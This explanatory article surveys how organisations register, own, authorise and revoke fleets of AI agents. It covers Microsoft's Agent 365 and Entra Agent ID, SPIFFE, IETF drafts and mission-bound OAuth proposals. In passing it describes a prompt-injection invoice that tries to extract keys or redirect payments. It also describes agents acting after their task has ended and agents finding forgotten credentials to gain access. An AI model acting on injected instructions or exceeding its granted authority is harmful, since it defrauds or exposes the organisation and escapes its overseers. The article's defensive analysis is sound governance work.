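# Managing large fleets of autonomous AI agents: registration, ownership, expiring authority and quarantine

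## What an agent fleet is and how service accounts are managed

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses its own actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no step-by-step direction from a person. It may search a file store, send an email, change a database record or make a payment. An organisation's fleet is all the agents it runs or is responsible for. To manage them, it has to know which agents exist, who is responsible for each, what each may do and for how long, and how to stop one that misbehaves. Firms have long done something similar for service accounts, which are accounts for programs rather than people, and much of the disagreement about agents is over how much of that practice still works for them.

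Microsoft has one of the largest agent fleets that any company has described publicly. In slides presented on 21 April, its IT department reported more than 500,000 enabled apps and agents in the company's Microsoft 365 office software, compared with about 200,000 employees (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft also sells Agent 365, a product for managing agents, so its descriptions of its own fleet also serve as advertising. Still, on one page of the slides the IT staff list their worries, asking how to prevent sprawl, how to contain the risk in what employees build, and "Will I know what is going on?"

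In Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026), Mike Powers, one of Microsoft's AI administrators, listed what he needs to know about each agent: its name, type, identifier, life cycle stage and owner, where it was created and where it is used. The slides also list a history of who created or modified the item, when, where, and what they changed. This history has to be live because investigators and auditors work from it. As a general rule, every agent must have two owners, one of them a full-time employee. Checking 500,000 entries by hand, at five minutes each, would take one person more than twenty working years, so the administrators use rules and scripts to find the agents whose permissions, connections or usage should be checked.

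### Identity, credential, token and authority

An agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices might be registered in the company's systems as invoice-agent-7. That entry is its identity, which it shares with no person or other program. Its credential is the secret key or certificate it uses to prove that identity. When it starts work, it presents the credential to the company's identity system and receives an access token, a digital pass that might last an hour. The token lets its holder read the invoice mailbox and submit payments through the bank's API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. The agent's authority is separate from this technical access. It comes from the finance director's decision that the agent may pay approved suppliers up to 5,000 euros per invoice for goods that have arrived.

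A token can allow an agent to do things it has no authority to do. If the bank's interface checks only the token, it will accept a payment of 50,000 euros to an unknown supplier, even though nobody authorised the agent to make it. And if the director changes her mind at ten past nine, a token that expires at ten o'clock may keep working for another fifty minutes.

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of the first sort. A team in a hurry gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders outside company policy, contracts renewed at outdated prices and altered bank details for suppliers, all of which the account's permissions allowed. This shortcut is easy to take because the service account already exists and works.

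### The life of a service account

An ordinary script could do the invoice job instead, running every night to match invoices against purchase orders and pay the ones that agree. Before the script goes live, the team that wrote it asks an administrator for an account. The administrator creates one and records which system it serves and who owns that system. The team lists what the code does (it reads the invoice and order tables and writes a payment file), and the administrator grants the rights needed for those actions and ideally no others.

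The account then needs a credential, usually a password, key or certificate that the program fetches from a protected store. The administrator periodically rotates the credential, issuing a new one and cancelling the old one, so that a stolen copy stops working. Once or twice a year, the system's owner reviews whether the program still needs the account. When the company shuts the program down, the administrator disables the account, waits to see whether anything else breaks, and then deletes it.

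Real accounts are often less tidy. Bradshaw, a practitioner who offers no measurements, writes on a personal site that the usual service identity has long-lived secrets and broad permissions across several systems. This is poor practice even for a script, but tolerable because the script uses only the few permissions its code calls for.

Each step in this routine depends on an assumption. Someone can set the right permissions only if they know in advance what the program will do, so the program must be known and its actions fixed. Rotation and yearly review make sense for an account that lasts for months or years. The record is complete only if an administrator creates every account and can refuse to create one that has no owner.

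### What is different about agents

Three differences come up repeatedly, some newer than others. An agent may exist for only a single task, it chooses its actions while it runs, and anyone who can call an API can create one. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026), a paper from a company that builds controls for agents, states these differences most compactly.

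Short-lived programs are already common in cloud software. Companies run much of their code in containers, which are packaged copies of a program that the platform starts when demand rises and removes when it falls, or as serverless functions, which exist only while they handle a request. Nobody registers each copy by hand. The platform checks what each copy is and where it is running, then issues a credential that expires within minutes. Oswal and Cadeddu build on a system of this type. One decision about permissions can cover a thousand copies of a function because they all run the same code for the same purpose, but it may not cover a thousand one-task agents, since each may be doing a different task.

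Not all agents are short-lived. Microsoft's *Exercise 1*, a training text for administrators, calls agents "long lived digital actors" that need the same life-cycle governance as service accounts. Microsoft's IT department deletes a personal agent when the employee who made it leaves, and keeps a team's agent for as long as the team keeps confirming that it is needed. Such agents can easily last past a yearly review.

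Creating agents without an administrator also has a precedent. IBM points to tools such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce, which let staff who are not engineers build agents with little or no code. Office workers were already building small applications this way, including 557,000 made with one tool, Power Apps, according to the same Microsoft slides. In cloud computing, developers' deployment scripts routinely create accounts that no administrator has looked at individually. Agents add to this problem and make it even less clear who is responsible. Prosus, a technology investment group, found that 14% of its agents were employees' personal assistants that belonged to no formal department.

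An agent chooses its actions at run time, which ordinary cloud software does not really do. A container may run for only four seconds, but it does what its code specifies. If an invoice arrives with a note that the supplier has changed banks, the nightly script ignores the note or rejects the invoice. The agent might email the supplier, search for the new details, or update the record and pay, depending on how the model interprets the note and which tools it has. An administrator can still list the tools, but no one can tell from the code which of them the agent will use, in what order, or with what amounts and recipients. Administrators therefore lose the basis on which they set a service account's permissions. Overly broad permissions that were harmless for the script allow actions that the agent may actually take.

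Agents vary a good deal in how much they can choose for themselves. Microsoft's *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026) describes the tools the company's own staff can use to build agents. Staff in every role can use the two simplest tools, which produce agents that only retrieve information, and the full version of Copilot Studio, which produces agents that complete tasks and connect to outside services. The most powerful tools, which automate whole workflows, are for developers. A retrieval agent chooses little more than what to look up, so a well-run service account with read-only rights would probably be enough to contain it, but not the invoice agent.

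People who accept all three differences still disagree about how to address them. Some would give agents accounts in today's identity systems and manage those accounts more strictly. Others would grant authority only for a mission, a task that a person has approved and recorded with its limits and end. A third group would check every action when the agent attempts it.

### How many agents companies have

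In April, the technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicted that an average global Fortune 500 company would have more than 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The number of agents would have to grow more than twentyfold every year. Writers on the subject quote this forecast more than any other figure, but Gartner's announcement does not explain how the firm made it.

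Measured growth is far below the forecast. According to CX Dive, the software company Salesforce found that the average number of agents per organisation nearly tripled between February 2025 and April 2026, and IBM cites another Salesforce report in which the average organisation has 12 or more agents. Salesforce's customers and survey respondents are not the Fortune 500, so these numbers do not refute the forecast, but they give it little support as a claim about the average.

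At least one company has nonetheless passed Gartner's mark. Microsoft's IT department cited more than 100,000 agents when the company announced Agent 365 in November 2025. By March 2026, Judson Althoff, who heads Microsoft's commercial business, was saying that the company could see more than 500,000, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Some of that increase may reflect better detection, since the later figure counts the agents Microsoft could see. With its third-quarter results, the bank UBS gave a narrower count of more than 12,700 personal agents that employees use in their daily work (PYMNTS, *UBS Employees Run 12,700 AI Agents as Bank Automation Accelerates*, 2026). Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November that Agent 365 customers had together registered more than 50 million agents since the product's launch in May.

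These figures count different things, so they should not be added up or ranked. One is the stored configuration, a saved set of instructions with a choice of model and tools, which does nothing until someone or something starts it. Another is the running instance, a single run of that configuration. A running agent may also start sub-agents, short-lived helpers that each take a piece of the task. These are counted only if the platform gives them their own entries.

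Microsoft's numbers show how much the apparent size of a fleet depends on the unit counted. Althoff said that the agents were producing more than 65,000 responses a day for employees. With half a million agents, at most about one in eight answered anyone on a typical day, though some may have worked in the background. By contrast, the company's Cowork agent, which can be a single entry in an inventory, had 58,000 active users by August 2026.

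Even for stored configurations, the number of agents a company has depends on what is counted as an agent. Orchestry's *From four admin portals to one Microsoft 365 agent inventory* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, describes four of Microsoft's administration screens. One lists only published agents, another includes drafts, and a third covers only agents made for the Teams chat program. Agents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document system, are files that an administrator has to search for site by site. According to Microsoft's documentation, the console for its identity system, Entra, shows only agents that have an Entra identity, while the inventory in Agent 365 also includes those without one.

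### Seven functions

Running a fleet involves seven functions. Registration means keeping a registry that lists every agent with its owner, purpose, permissions and status. Only 18% of organisations have a current and complete registry, according to IBM's own research. Ownership means that every agent has an accountable owner, a named person who answers for its purpose and continued existence. Microsoft calls this person the sponsor and uses "owner" for the technical administrator. An agent that has no accountable owner but can still act is an orphaned agent. Finding dormant agents means looking for those that have stopped acting but still hold usable permissions, such as an invoice agent for a subsidiary that the company sold last year.

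Expiry sets when authority ends, often through a lease, which is a right that lapses at a set time unless someone renews it. If the company wants the authority back sooner, it can revoke it. Delegation means that an agent passes some of its authority to another agent, as when the invoice agent has a helper check delivery notes. Settling collisions means deciding which agent gives way when two work against each other, as when a cash-management agent holds back payments that the invoice agent keeps submitting. Quarantine cuts a suspect agent off from resources and other agents but keeps its state, so that investigators can work out what it did.

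It also matters here whether a company counts agents by stored configuration or by running instance. Owners and registry entries are easiest to assign to configurations, because these persist, but delegation, collisions and quarantine concern running instances. A company that tracks only configurations may need to stop one invoice agent and find forty copies running under the same name.

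## The case for extending existing identity systems to agents

Most companies already have a system that creates accounts, issues tokens and records who used what. People who want to extend it to agents argue that most problems with agents have familiar causes and known remedies. If the purchasing agent in Bradshaw's example had used its own account that could only place orders, instead of a borrowed one, it could not have changed suppliers' bank details. It might still have placed bad orders, but the company could have prevented the most dangerous error with tools it already had.

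The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose security guidelines many companies follow, has put this argument most plainly. Its post *Back to the Future*, written by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo and published on 27 August 2026, describes five bad habits in early agent projects. Employees share their passwords with agents. Developers give agents API keys, fixed strings that work for anyone who gets hold of them. Companies grant agents much more access than their tasks require. Agents run on employees' laptops under the employees' accounts, so nobody can tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent took an action. And companies rely on a person to approve each step, until the person starts clicking "allow" without reading. Even this last habit has a precedent, in an attack where a thief sends the victim repeated login prompts until the victim accepts one.

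Fisher and Galluzzo name an existing remedy for most of these habits. An agent can have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it. Tokens can be short-lived, valid for only one service, and bound to a secret key, so that a stolen copy is useless without the key. An agent on a laptop can run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach. For approvals, however, they know of no standard and point to early practices such as having the user approve a whole plan of actions in advance.

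Administrators also already know how to run existing identity systems, and auditors know how to check them. An auditor who asks who approved a program's access to the payment system, and when someone last reviewed it, can ask the same about an agent and look in the same place for the answer. A separate system for agents would need its own list of staff, its own logs and its own procedure for when people leave. If a clerk resigns and the company closes her account only in the main system, an agent she set up in the separate one may keep running until somebody remembers it. These arguments are plausible, but they rest more on experience than on measurement. Fisher and Galluzzo mention numerous serious incidents involving long-lived tokens without counting them, and they do not compare companies that extended their identity systems with companies that bought new ones.

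The proposal comes in two forms. Engineers who run cloud software tend to treat an agent as a workload, their word for a running program, while Microsoft's identity products treat it more like an employee.

### The agent as a running program

A program usually proves its identity with a secret that somebody has to store where the program can find it, often in a configuration file where others can find it too. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for giving identities to workloads, removes the need for this initial secret. SPIRE is software that implements the standard.

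Suppose the invoice agent runs in a container on the company's cloud platform. Before the agent starts, an administrator records a rule in SPIRE that assigns the identifier finance/invoice-agent to any program started from the approved invoice-agent image in the finance department's section of the platform. When the agent starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE component on the same machine, without presenting a password. The component uses the operating system to identify the process that sent the request, and the container platform to check which image the process came from and where it is running. If these properties match the rule, SPIRE issues a certificate that ties the identifier to a new cryptographic key and expires after, say, fifteen minutes. The agent uses the key to prove to other systems that the certificate is its own. For as long as it runs, the agent gets a new certificate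 and key shortly before the current certificate expires.

Engineers call the checking step attestation. If someone swaps the image for an altered one, the check fails and the program gets no certificate. A thief who copies both the certificate and the key can use them for at most 15 minutes. The method also suits agents created for a single task, because no administrator has to do anything when one starts.

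Attestation shows which program is running, which is nearly everything a company needs to know about the nightly script. It shows much less of what the company needs to know about the invoice agent, whose behavior also depends on the invoices it reads after the check. If one of them has a note about a new bank account, the agent's certificate stays valid whether it questions the note or pays the money to a thief.

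The certificate may not distinguish one copy of an agent from another either. Under the rule above, all forty copies of the invoice agent would receive the same identifier, each with a different key. Administrators can write narrower rules, but they first have to decide what counts as one agent. OAuth, the main standard for granting programs limited access, has the same problem. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports on a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Much of the discussion of agents there covered problems the standards community has worked on for decades, but Flanagan admits that the community has not always been precise about whether an identifier stands for a piece of software or one running instance of it.

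### What an IETF draft reuses and what it leaves out

An agent with an identity still needs permission to act. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing standards can provide both. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that has no official standing and lapses after six months at most, in this case on 7 January 2027. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, several of which sell identity products. They propose no new protocols and head one section "Agents are workloads". They argue that developers who design identity schemes for agents in isolation often reinvent what already exists and risk building systems that cannot work together.

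The draft takes its identities from WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF effort whose identity model includes SPIFFE's. Every agent has exactly one identifier, which stays the same for the life of the identity. Its credentials must carry an expiry time and should be short-lived, though the draft gives no figure. A certificate can prove identity at the two ends of a connection, but traffic in large companies often passes through intermediaries that end one connection and open another. To handle this, WIMSE lets the agent sign each request with its own key, so that the system at the far end can still check who sent it.

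The draft uses OAuth for permissions, which many people have used when an app asked to read their calendar. Suppose a clerk, Anna, wants the invoice agent to read her mailbox. The agent sends her browser to the company's authorisation server, where she logs in and approves the request without giving the agent her password. The server sends a code back to the agent, which exchanges it for an access token, using its own certificate to prove its identity. The token identifies the agent in one field and Anna in another, so the mail system can take both into account. An agent that is not working for a particular user can obtain a token in its own name.

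An access token often allows more than a single job needs. If a payment request passes through several internal services, the first can exchange the access token for a transaction token that is valid only for that payment. Someone who finds the transaction token in a log file cannot use it to pay a different amount. The authorisation server can also require a person's approval, for example by sending a notification to their phone. Clicking "OK" in the agent's own window does not authorise anything until the server turns the click into a formal grant. The proposed approval protocol fits poorly when the need for approval arises in the middle of a task.

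Most of this would apply to any program, but with agents, the language model must also never have access to the credentials. The code around the model holds them and makes the calls. An invoice may contain hidden instructions to reveal the keys, an attack known as prompt injection, but the model cannot reveal keys it has no access to. It can still request a payment, though, and the surrounding code will use the keys to carry it out.

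The draft requires tamper-evident logs for auditors. Each record must include at least the agent, the user if there is one, the resource, the requested action, the decision and the time. An investigator could see from such a log that invoice-agent-7 changed a supplier's bank details at 02:14 on Anna's behalf, and that the system allowed it.

Kasselman and colleagues leave the format of policies and the criteria for compliance to each company, because companies' needs differ so much. They also don't specify how to turn a mission into a set of permissions, which is a more serious omission. If the finance director tells an agent to pay this month's suppliers, someone or something has to work out that this means reading one mailbox, checking two tables and making payments up to a certain amount. They expect this to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access, but don't say who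 does the planning. For a service account, an administrator worked out the permissions once, by finding out what the code does. If the agent's own model does the planning, the agent chooses which permissions to request, and the company depends on the person or rule that approves the request.

### The agent as a kind of employee

Microsoft's Entra system, which companies use to manage staff accounts, now also offers accounts for agents under the name Agent ID. Microsoft says companies can govern these "in the same style as you would govern human identities". An agent can have a sponsor, much as an employee has a manager, and can receive access that ends on a set date.

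The product adds several kinds of object to a company's directory, the database where Entra keeps accounts. A blueprint is the template for a kind of agent. An agent identity is the account of one agent made from that blueprint, and it has its own access rights. An agent user is an optional second account for an agent that has to work in systems built for people, such as Teams. When a blueprint comes from another company, a blueprint principal represents it in the local directory and creates the agent identities there.

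A software firm that sells an invoice agent, for example, would write one blueprint. A customer would add the blueprint principal to its own directory and use it to create one agent identity for its German subsidiary and another for its French one. If the French agent has to message employees in Teams about late deliveries, it also gets an agent user. The customer can then give the two agents different rights and tell them apart in its records.

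An agent identity inherits delegated permissions from its blueprint. These permissions limit what the agent can do for a signed-in user. If the blueprint includes permission to read mail, an agent made from it can read Anna's mail while acting for her, but only what Anna could open herself. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a third-party log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that agent identities, unlike ordinary apps, cannot show the user a consent screen when they need a further permission. Somebody therefore has to authorise the permissions in advance through the blueprint. An agent identity can also receive rights that other agents made from the same blueprint lack, including membership of security groups and some directory roles, though Microsoft blocks the most powerful administrator roles.

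Inheritance helps with large fleets because one decision covers every agent of the same kind. But if those agents do different jobs, a blueprint broad enough for all of them gives each one more access than it needs. An administrator may not have seen the blueprint, because a setting recorded in the same log lets any user in the directory create one.

A company can use both forms together. Microsoft has published instructions for connecting agents on Amazon's and Google's clouds to Agent ID, so an agent can run as a workload on one provider's platform and have an account in another's directory.

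### What NIST has done so far

The main official support for this approach is a February 2026 NIST proposal, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026). It outlines a project at the agency's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The project would apply existing identity standards to agents. Besides OAuth and SPIFFE, the proposal lists OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, and SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems. It also includes the Model Context Protocol, a newer standard for connecting models to tools, which relies on OAuth for permissions.

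Many of these standards are well established. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026), the foundation has worked on identity standards for nearly two decades. But NIST describes WIMSE as still emerging, and existing standards cover proving an agent's identity better than they cover carrying detailed permissions across a chain of systems.

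The proposed project covers only agents inside an organisation that can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. It leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. This is a sensible place to start for fleet management, since a fleet consists of the organisation's own agents. Booth and colleagues also exclude systems that only look up documents to help a model answer questions.

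The paper is more tentative about whether existing standards are enough. Its questions for readers include how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, whether the descriptive data attached to an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task, and how an agent might convey the intent of an action. The paper does not answer these questions, and an administrator setting up the invoice agent would need answers to all of them.

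The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November. The notice still described the demonstration project as planned. On the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence), the NCCoE has released a summary of the comments and opened a resource hub. It is still inviting feedback.

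In the meantime, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on 15 September for protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, which cover token theft in general. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in the series that began with *Back to the Future*, followed on 27 October. Companies therefore have principles and a list of standards from NIST, but not yet the tested example system that the NCCoE set out to build.

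### Two gaps in Microsoft's products

Microsoft's documentation describes two cases in which its agent accounts do less than an administrator might expect. One occurs in Foundry, the company's platform for building agents. When a developer creates the first agent in a Foundry project, the platform sets up one agent identity for the whole project, and every unpublished agent in the project logs in with it. Suppose a project contains an agent that reads invoices, another that writes to suppliers and a third that updates bank details. If a supplier's details change overnight, the company cannot tell which agent was responsible from a login record that shows only the project's identity. All three agents also get the right to update bank details once somebody gives it to the project's identity. This is the same problem as Bradshaw's borrowed account, on a smaller scale. Publishing an agent gives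 it a blueprint and an identity of its own.

The other case involves Conditional Access, the part of Entra that decides whether to issue a token based on who is asking, for which resource and under what conditions. An administrator can write a policy for agent identities, such as one that blocks every agent the company has not approved. The policy works when an agent acts in its own name, as in Microsoft's example of an agent that generates a daily report and sends it to a group of employees.

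Conditional Access policies for agent identities do not apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user. The agent receives a token from the user's login, but this token is valid only for the agent's own application. To read the user's mail, the agent exchanges it for a second token, which is valid for the mail system. The user is still the subject of the second token, meaning the party whose access it represents, so Conditional Access applies the policies for users and groups instead, according to Microsoft. Microsoft describes this on-behalf-of pattern as the most common way for agents to gain access, so a policy that seems to cover every agent may miss much of what the agents do.

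Administrators have some control over this traffic because Entra also checks the token exchange, and Microsoft publishes a guide to setting policies for it. But a policy that specifies only Anna and the mail system also applies when she opens her mail herself, so using it to block the agent would block her too. By contrast, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, policies for users, even "all users", do not apply to agent users, and the administrator has to select agents explicitly.

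Supporters of extending identity systems can reply that these are gaps in Microsoft's products, not flaws in the approach. The shared Foundry identity breaks the Kasselman draft's basic rule that every agent must have a unique identifier. Microsoft already follows that rule for published agents and could follow it before publication too. On-behalf-of tokens already contain much of the necessary information. According to Microsoft, they keep the user's identity and name the agent's blueprint as the acting party. Conditional Access could use both, just as Kasselman and colleagues expect a mail system to consider the agent as well as Anna.

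Microsoft has also been closing such gaps fairly quickly. An earlier version of its guide to agent users offered administrators only one option, a policy for "all agents acting as a user". The change log now lists more, including network location and the risk level Entra assigns to the agent. According to the log, Microsoft once could not move existing Copilot Studio agents to Agent ID without recreating them, but it began moving them automatically in September 2026.

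The reply is convincing about shared identities, since nothing about agents requires them to share an account. It also seems partly right about on-behalf-of traffic. Microsoft could usefully let administrators stop a particular agent from acting for anyone. But that policy would only determine whether the agent may use Anna's mailbox, not whether Anna wanted the email it is about to send. A reader made this objection in a comment on NIST's August post, writing that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Fisher and Galluzzo accept that the standards will have to evolve, and they warn that even an agent with strictly limited access may exploit vulnerabilities or find forgotten credentials that give it more access.

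## The case for tying authority to an approved task

Karl McGuinness, an independent author of identity standards proposals, argues that companies are governing the wrong thing. In his hypothetical example, a chief financial officer's agent is reading confidential figures for a board presentation shortly before the company goes public. The board approves the presentation at 2:00, so the agent no longer has any reason to read the figures, but at 2:05 it is still reading them. Its token is valid, the access policy permits each request, and the service that broadcasts revocations is running normally, but none of these controls has a record that the work is over.

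A human analyst would probably have closed the files when the meeting ended. Access systems could rely on people to judge when a task was over, because few employees keep working on something that nobody wants any more. An agent, however, may continue until its instructions or its platform stop it. Service accounts can also outlive their purpose, but a forgotten agent can find new material to read.

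Rotating an agent's credential does not stop it from working on a cancelled project. Suppose the company cancels a project at two in the afternoon and issues the agent a new key at three the next morning. A thief with the old key loses access, but the agent carries on with the project using the new one. Shorter-lived tokens don't stop the agent either if it can renew them, because the server that renews them checks the agent's identity and permissions but has no information about the project.

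McGuinness wants companies to govern the mission instead. So do Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, and contributors to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on identity standards. McGuinness argues in *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction* that OAuth covers issuing credentials and passing them on, but has no way to represent the lasting task they serve. He and Hardt propose that a server keep a record of that task and give the agent access only while the record is open.

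### Five ways delegated authority fails

The Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* concerns failures that can happen without a break-in. Bucci, Caballero and Karp describe the threat as "the valid request made for an invalid reason" and sort such failures into five kinds.

Bounding fails when a company sets the limits too wide, for example by letting the invoice agent pay any supplier when its task concerns only one. Attestation fails when the logs show a payment but nothing links it to the decision that authorised it. Enforcement fails if the company checks authority only when it issues a token. The finance agent at 2:05 is an example. Both McGuinness and the Foundation call its behaviour ghost execution, meaning that valid credentials keep authorising actions after their purpose has ended. Authentication fails when a thief steals the agent's key and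 can then do everything the agent is allowed to do. Interpretation fails when the director tells the agent to clear the backlog and it pays invoices that the company is disputing, which can happen even if every technical check passes.

The list comes from reasoning about how systems work. Bucci and colleagues write that each failure has documented counterparts in real systems, but they do not count those counterparts, so a company cannot use the list to decide which failure to fix first.

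Bucci and colleagues also want systems to track whether the person behind an agent can still direct or stop it, which access controls ignore. If the finance director is in hospital, her agent will go on following her last instructions. They propose five states for the person, from normal to permanently incapacitated, with different rules for the agent in each. A system would have to infer the state from signs such as whether the person still responds, and they leave open who would have the authority to decide which state applies.

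### One mission from proposal to end

Kasselman and colleagues left open how to turn a mission into permissions. *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) aims to fill that gap. Its worked example is an agent that checks a company's third-quarter invoices against its books for an employee named Alice.

The agent first sends the authorisation server a statement of the task: "Reconcile Q3 invoices and post adjustments under $500." The statement names the accounting system the agent needs, restricts the agent to invoices issued in that quarter, describes a successful result and sets an end date of 31 December 2026. It also requires the approver to log in with a second factor and limits the server to issuing tokens 200 times. The agent sends the statement directly to the server rather than through Alice's browser, where someone could tamper with it. So far the statement is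 only a proposal and gives the agent no access.

The server derives a list of two permissions from the statement. The first lets the agent read invoices issued between 1 July and 30 September. The second lets it write journal entries (adjustments to the books) of up to $500 each. The list does not include making payments or changing suppliers' bank details, so the agent cannot get a token for either under this mission.

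Even in this simple example, the permissions do not exactly match the task. The task is limited to adjustments under $500, but the permissions also allow one of exactly $500. The limit applies to each entry, and the draft defines no overall budget, so the agent could post a hundred adjustments of $499. Alice's success criteria require every adjustment to refer to a source invoice, but the draft forbids the server to base permissions on those criteria, so none of the listed permissions enforces this requirement.

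Alice now has to approve. The server must show her the permissions it has derived and the agent's description of the task, visibly separated so that the agent cannot pass off its own text as the official list. One person is accountable for the approval. Here Alice is both the approver and the person the agent works for, but her manager could approve on her behalf, and the record would then name them both. A company that wants two approvals has to collect the second outside the protocol.

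When she agrees, the server computes two hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different string. Both follow the same formula:

hash = SHA-256(standard form of {type, issuer, value})

The value is the task statement for the intent hash and the list of permissions for the authority hash. The type identifies which hash it is, so nobody can present one as the other, and the issuer ties the hash to this particular server. The standard form fixes details such as field order, because two programs that wrote the same data differently would otherwise get different hashes.

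McGuinness keeps the hashes separate because people use them separately. The accounting system may need the agent's permissions but not the reason for them, while an auditor may hold only the statement of the task. If someone later raises the ceiling in the record from $500 to $5,000, the authority hash will no longer match it. McGuinness acknowledges that the hashes cannot show that Alice understood what she approved, or that her screen displayed the list correctly.

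The server stores a mission record containing a random identifier, the statement, the permissions, both hashes, the names of the approver and the agent, the version of the policy that the server used to derive the permissions, the start and end dates, and a state. The state begins as "active" and is the only part of the record that can change. If the agent needs more access, someone has to approve a new mission. The company must keep the record for a set period after the mission ends so that auditors can consult it.

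The agent can now get an access token, which in the example lasts five minutes. The token contains the permissions and a mission claim, a field that holds the mission's identifier, the address of the server that approved the mission, and the authority hash. The accounting system can read the permissions from the token without contacting the server. It must refuse the request if it finds a limit it cannot enforce. An older system that supports only OAuth's broad permission labels would not apply the $500 limit, so a company has to check what its systems support before it relies on such a limit.

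The agent may ask for a token with fewer permissions than the mission allows, such as one that only lets it read invoices. It can also pass part of its authority to a helper agent, but never more than it has. Each time the server issues or renews a token, that counts towards the limit of 200. An agent using five-minute tokens one after another would reach the limit in less than 17 hours.

The mission ends when someone revokes it or when its end date arrives. Alice or an administrator can revoke it by its identifier, without having any of the agent's tokens. The server then stops issuing or renewing tokens for it. A token the agent already has keeps working until it expires, unless the accounting system checks the mission's status with the server at each request. In the boardroom case, if someone had revoked the mission at 2:00, a five-minute token issued just before then would have expired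 just before 2:05.

This design does more about bounding and attestation than about the rest of the Foundation's five failures. It partly addresses enforcement, because the server stops issuing tokens once it knows a task is over. It leaves authentication mainly to existing standards. It helps only partly with interpretation, because Alice can see before the work begins how the server understood the task, but not how the model will read an ambiguous invoice three weeks later.

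### Hardt's alternative

*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) describes a new protocol that includes missions and does not extend OAuth. In Hardt's example, an agent proposes to plan and book a trip to Japan for two people for about $5,000, and to show them an itinerary before it books anything. The approved text is the core of the mission. Lists of approved tools and websites can accompany it, but they do not limit the agent. A "person server" keeps the mission and makes decisions for the person behind the agent. When the agent wants access to another site, the server compares the request with the text and with a log of the agent's actions so far. If the hotel is full, the agent records the change of plan, and the server accepts it or asks the person. When the agent thinks it has finished, it sends a summary, and the mission closes as completed only if the person accepts. An earlier draft, *AAuth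 Mission* (Hardt, 2026), traced the idea to the military doctrine of mission command, in which commanders set an objective and its constraints and let their units decide how to carry it out.

The two designs suit different agents. With McGuinness's list, an auditor can check whether a payment was within the mission by comparing two entries. Hardt's server has to judge whether a request fits a paragraph of prose, and according to his earlier draft, it might use rules, an AI model or a human reviewer. That makes the limit harder to check but allows for work that nobody can plan in advance. A list would be easy to write for the invoice agent but hard to write for an agent that researches competitors. In *Mission Architecture on AAuth*, McGuinness calls the back-and-forth approval process in Hardt's protocol a more natural fit for agents than OAuth's browser redirects.

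### Somebody has to report that the task is over

The board's vote at 2:00 did not change anything in a computer system. A mission record can stop the finance agent only after someone updates the record, and the person responsible may still be in the boardroom. This is the most serious objection to missions, because they are supposed to solve ghost execution.

In McGuinness's draft, a mission can be active, revoked or expired, but there is no state for finished work. If Alice's agent finishes the invoices on 20 October, its mission stays active until 31 December unless someone revokes it, and for those ten weeks the agent can still get tokens to adjust the books. An optional companion draft adds a way to mark a mission as complete.

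Hardt would have the agent propose completion. This works when the agent can detect that it has finished, such as after booking the flights and the hotel, but the finance agent can't detect that the board has voted. Hardt's earlier draft also sketched how business software might report such events. For example, when an engineer closes a support ticket, the ticket system could signal the server to end the mission of the agent working on it. That would suit work that begins with a ticket, but many tasks begin with a chat message or a remark in a meeting. For those, the company has to rely on the end date, which is someone's guess at how long the task will take.

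Missions therefore make it easier to act on the end of a task, though they don't detect it. Once somebody knows that the project is over, they have only one record to close. Without that record, an administrator would have to find every token that the agent and its helpers could still renew, and might have to disable an account that the agent also needs for other work. This is a considerable advantage in a company with thousands of agents.

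Closing the record does not undo what the agent has already done. If the agent posted 140 wrong adjustments before Alice noticed, they remain in the books. The same is true of any system that controls access, so this is little reason to prefer another one. Missions may help with correcting the adjustments, because McGuinness recommends that each system log the mission's identifier with every request it serves. An accountant could search for the identifier and find all 140.

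### Who decides what a task requires

McGuinness only partly closes that gap. He specifies what the resulting list looks like and how to compare two lists, but each server uses its own policy to produce its list. Two servers given the same statement may therefore grant different permissions. McGuinness says this is intended, because the owner of a system should decide what others may do with it. He adds that servers already differ in this way in handling ordinary OAuth requests.

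McGuinness's draft allows two methods of setting an agent's permissions. In the first, the agent proposes specific permissions and the server narrows them according to its policy. The same proposal under the same policy version must always give the same result, so an auditor can repeat the calculation. In the second, the server generates the permissions from the free text of the task, perhaps with the help of an AI model. The result may vary between attempts, and McGuinness advises against this method where different vendors' systems have to agree.

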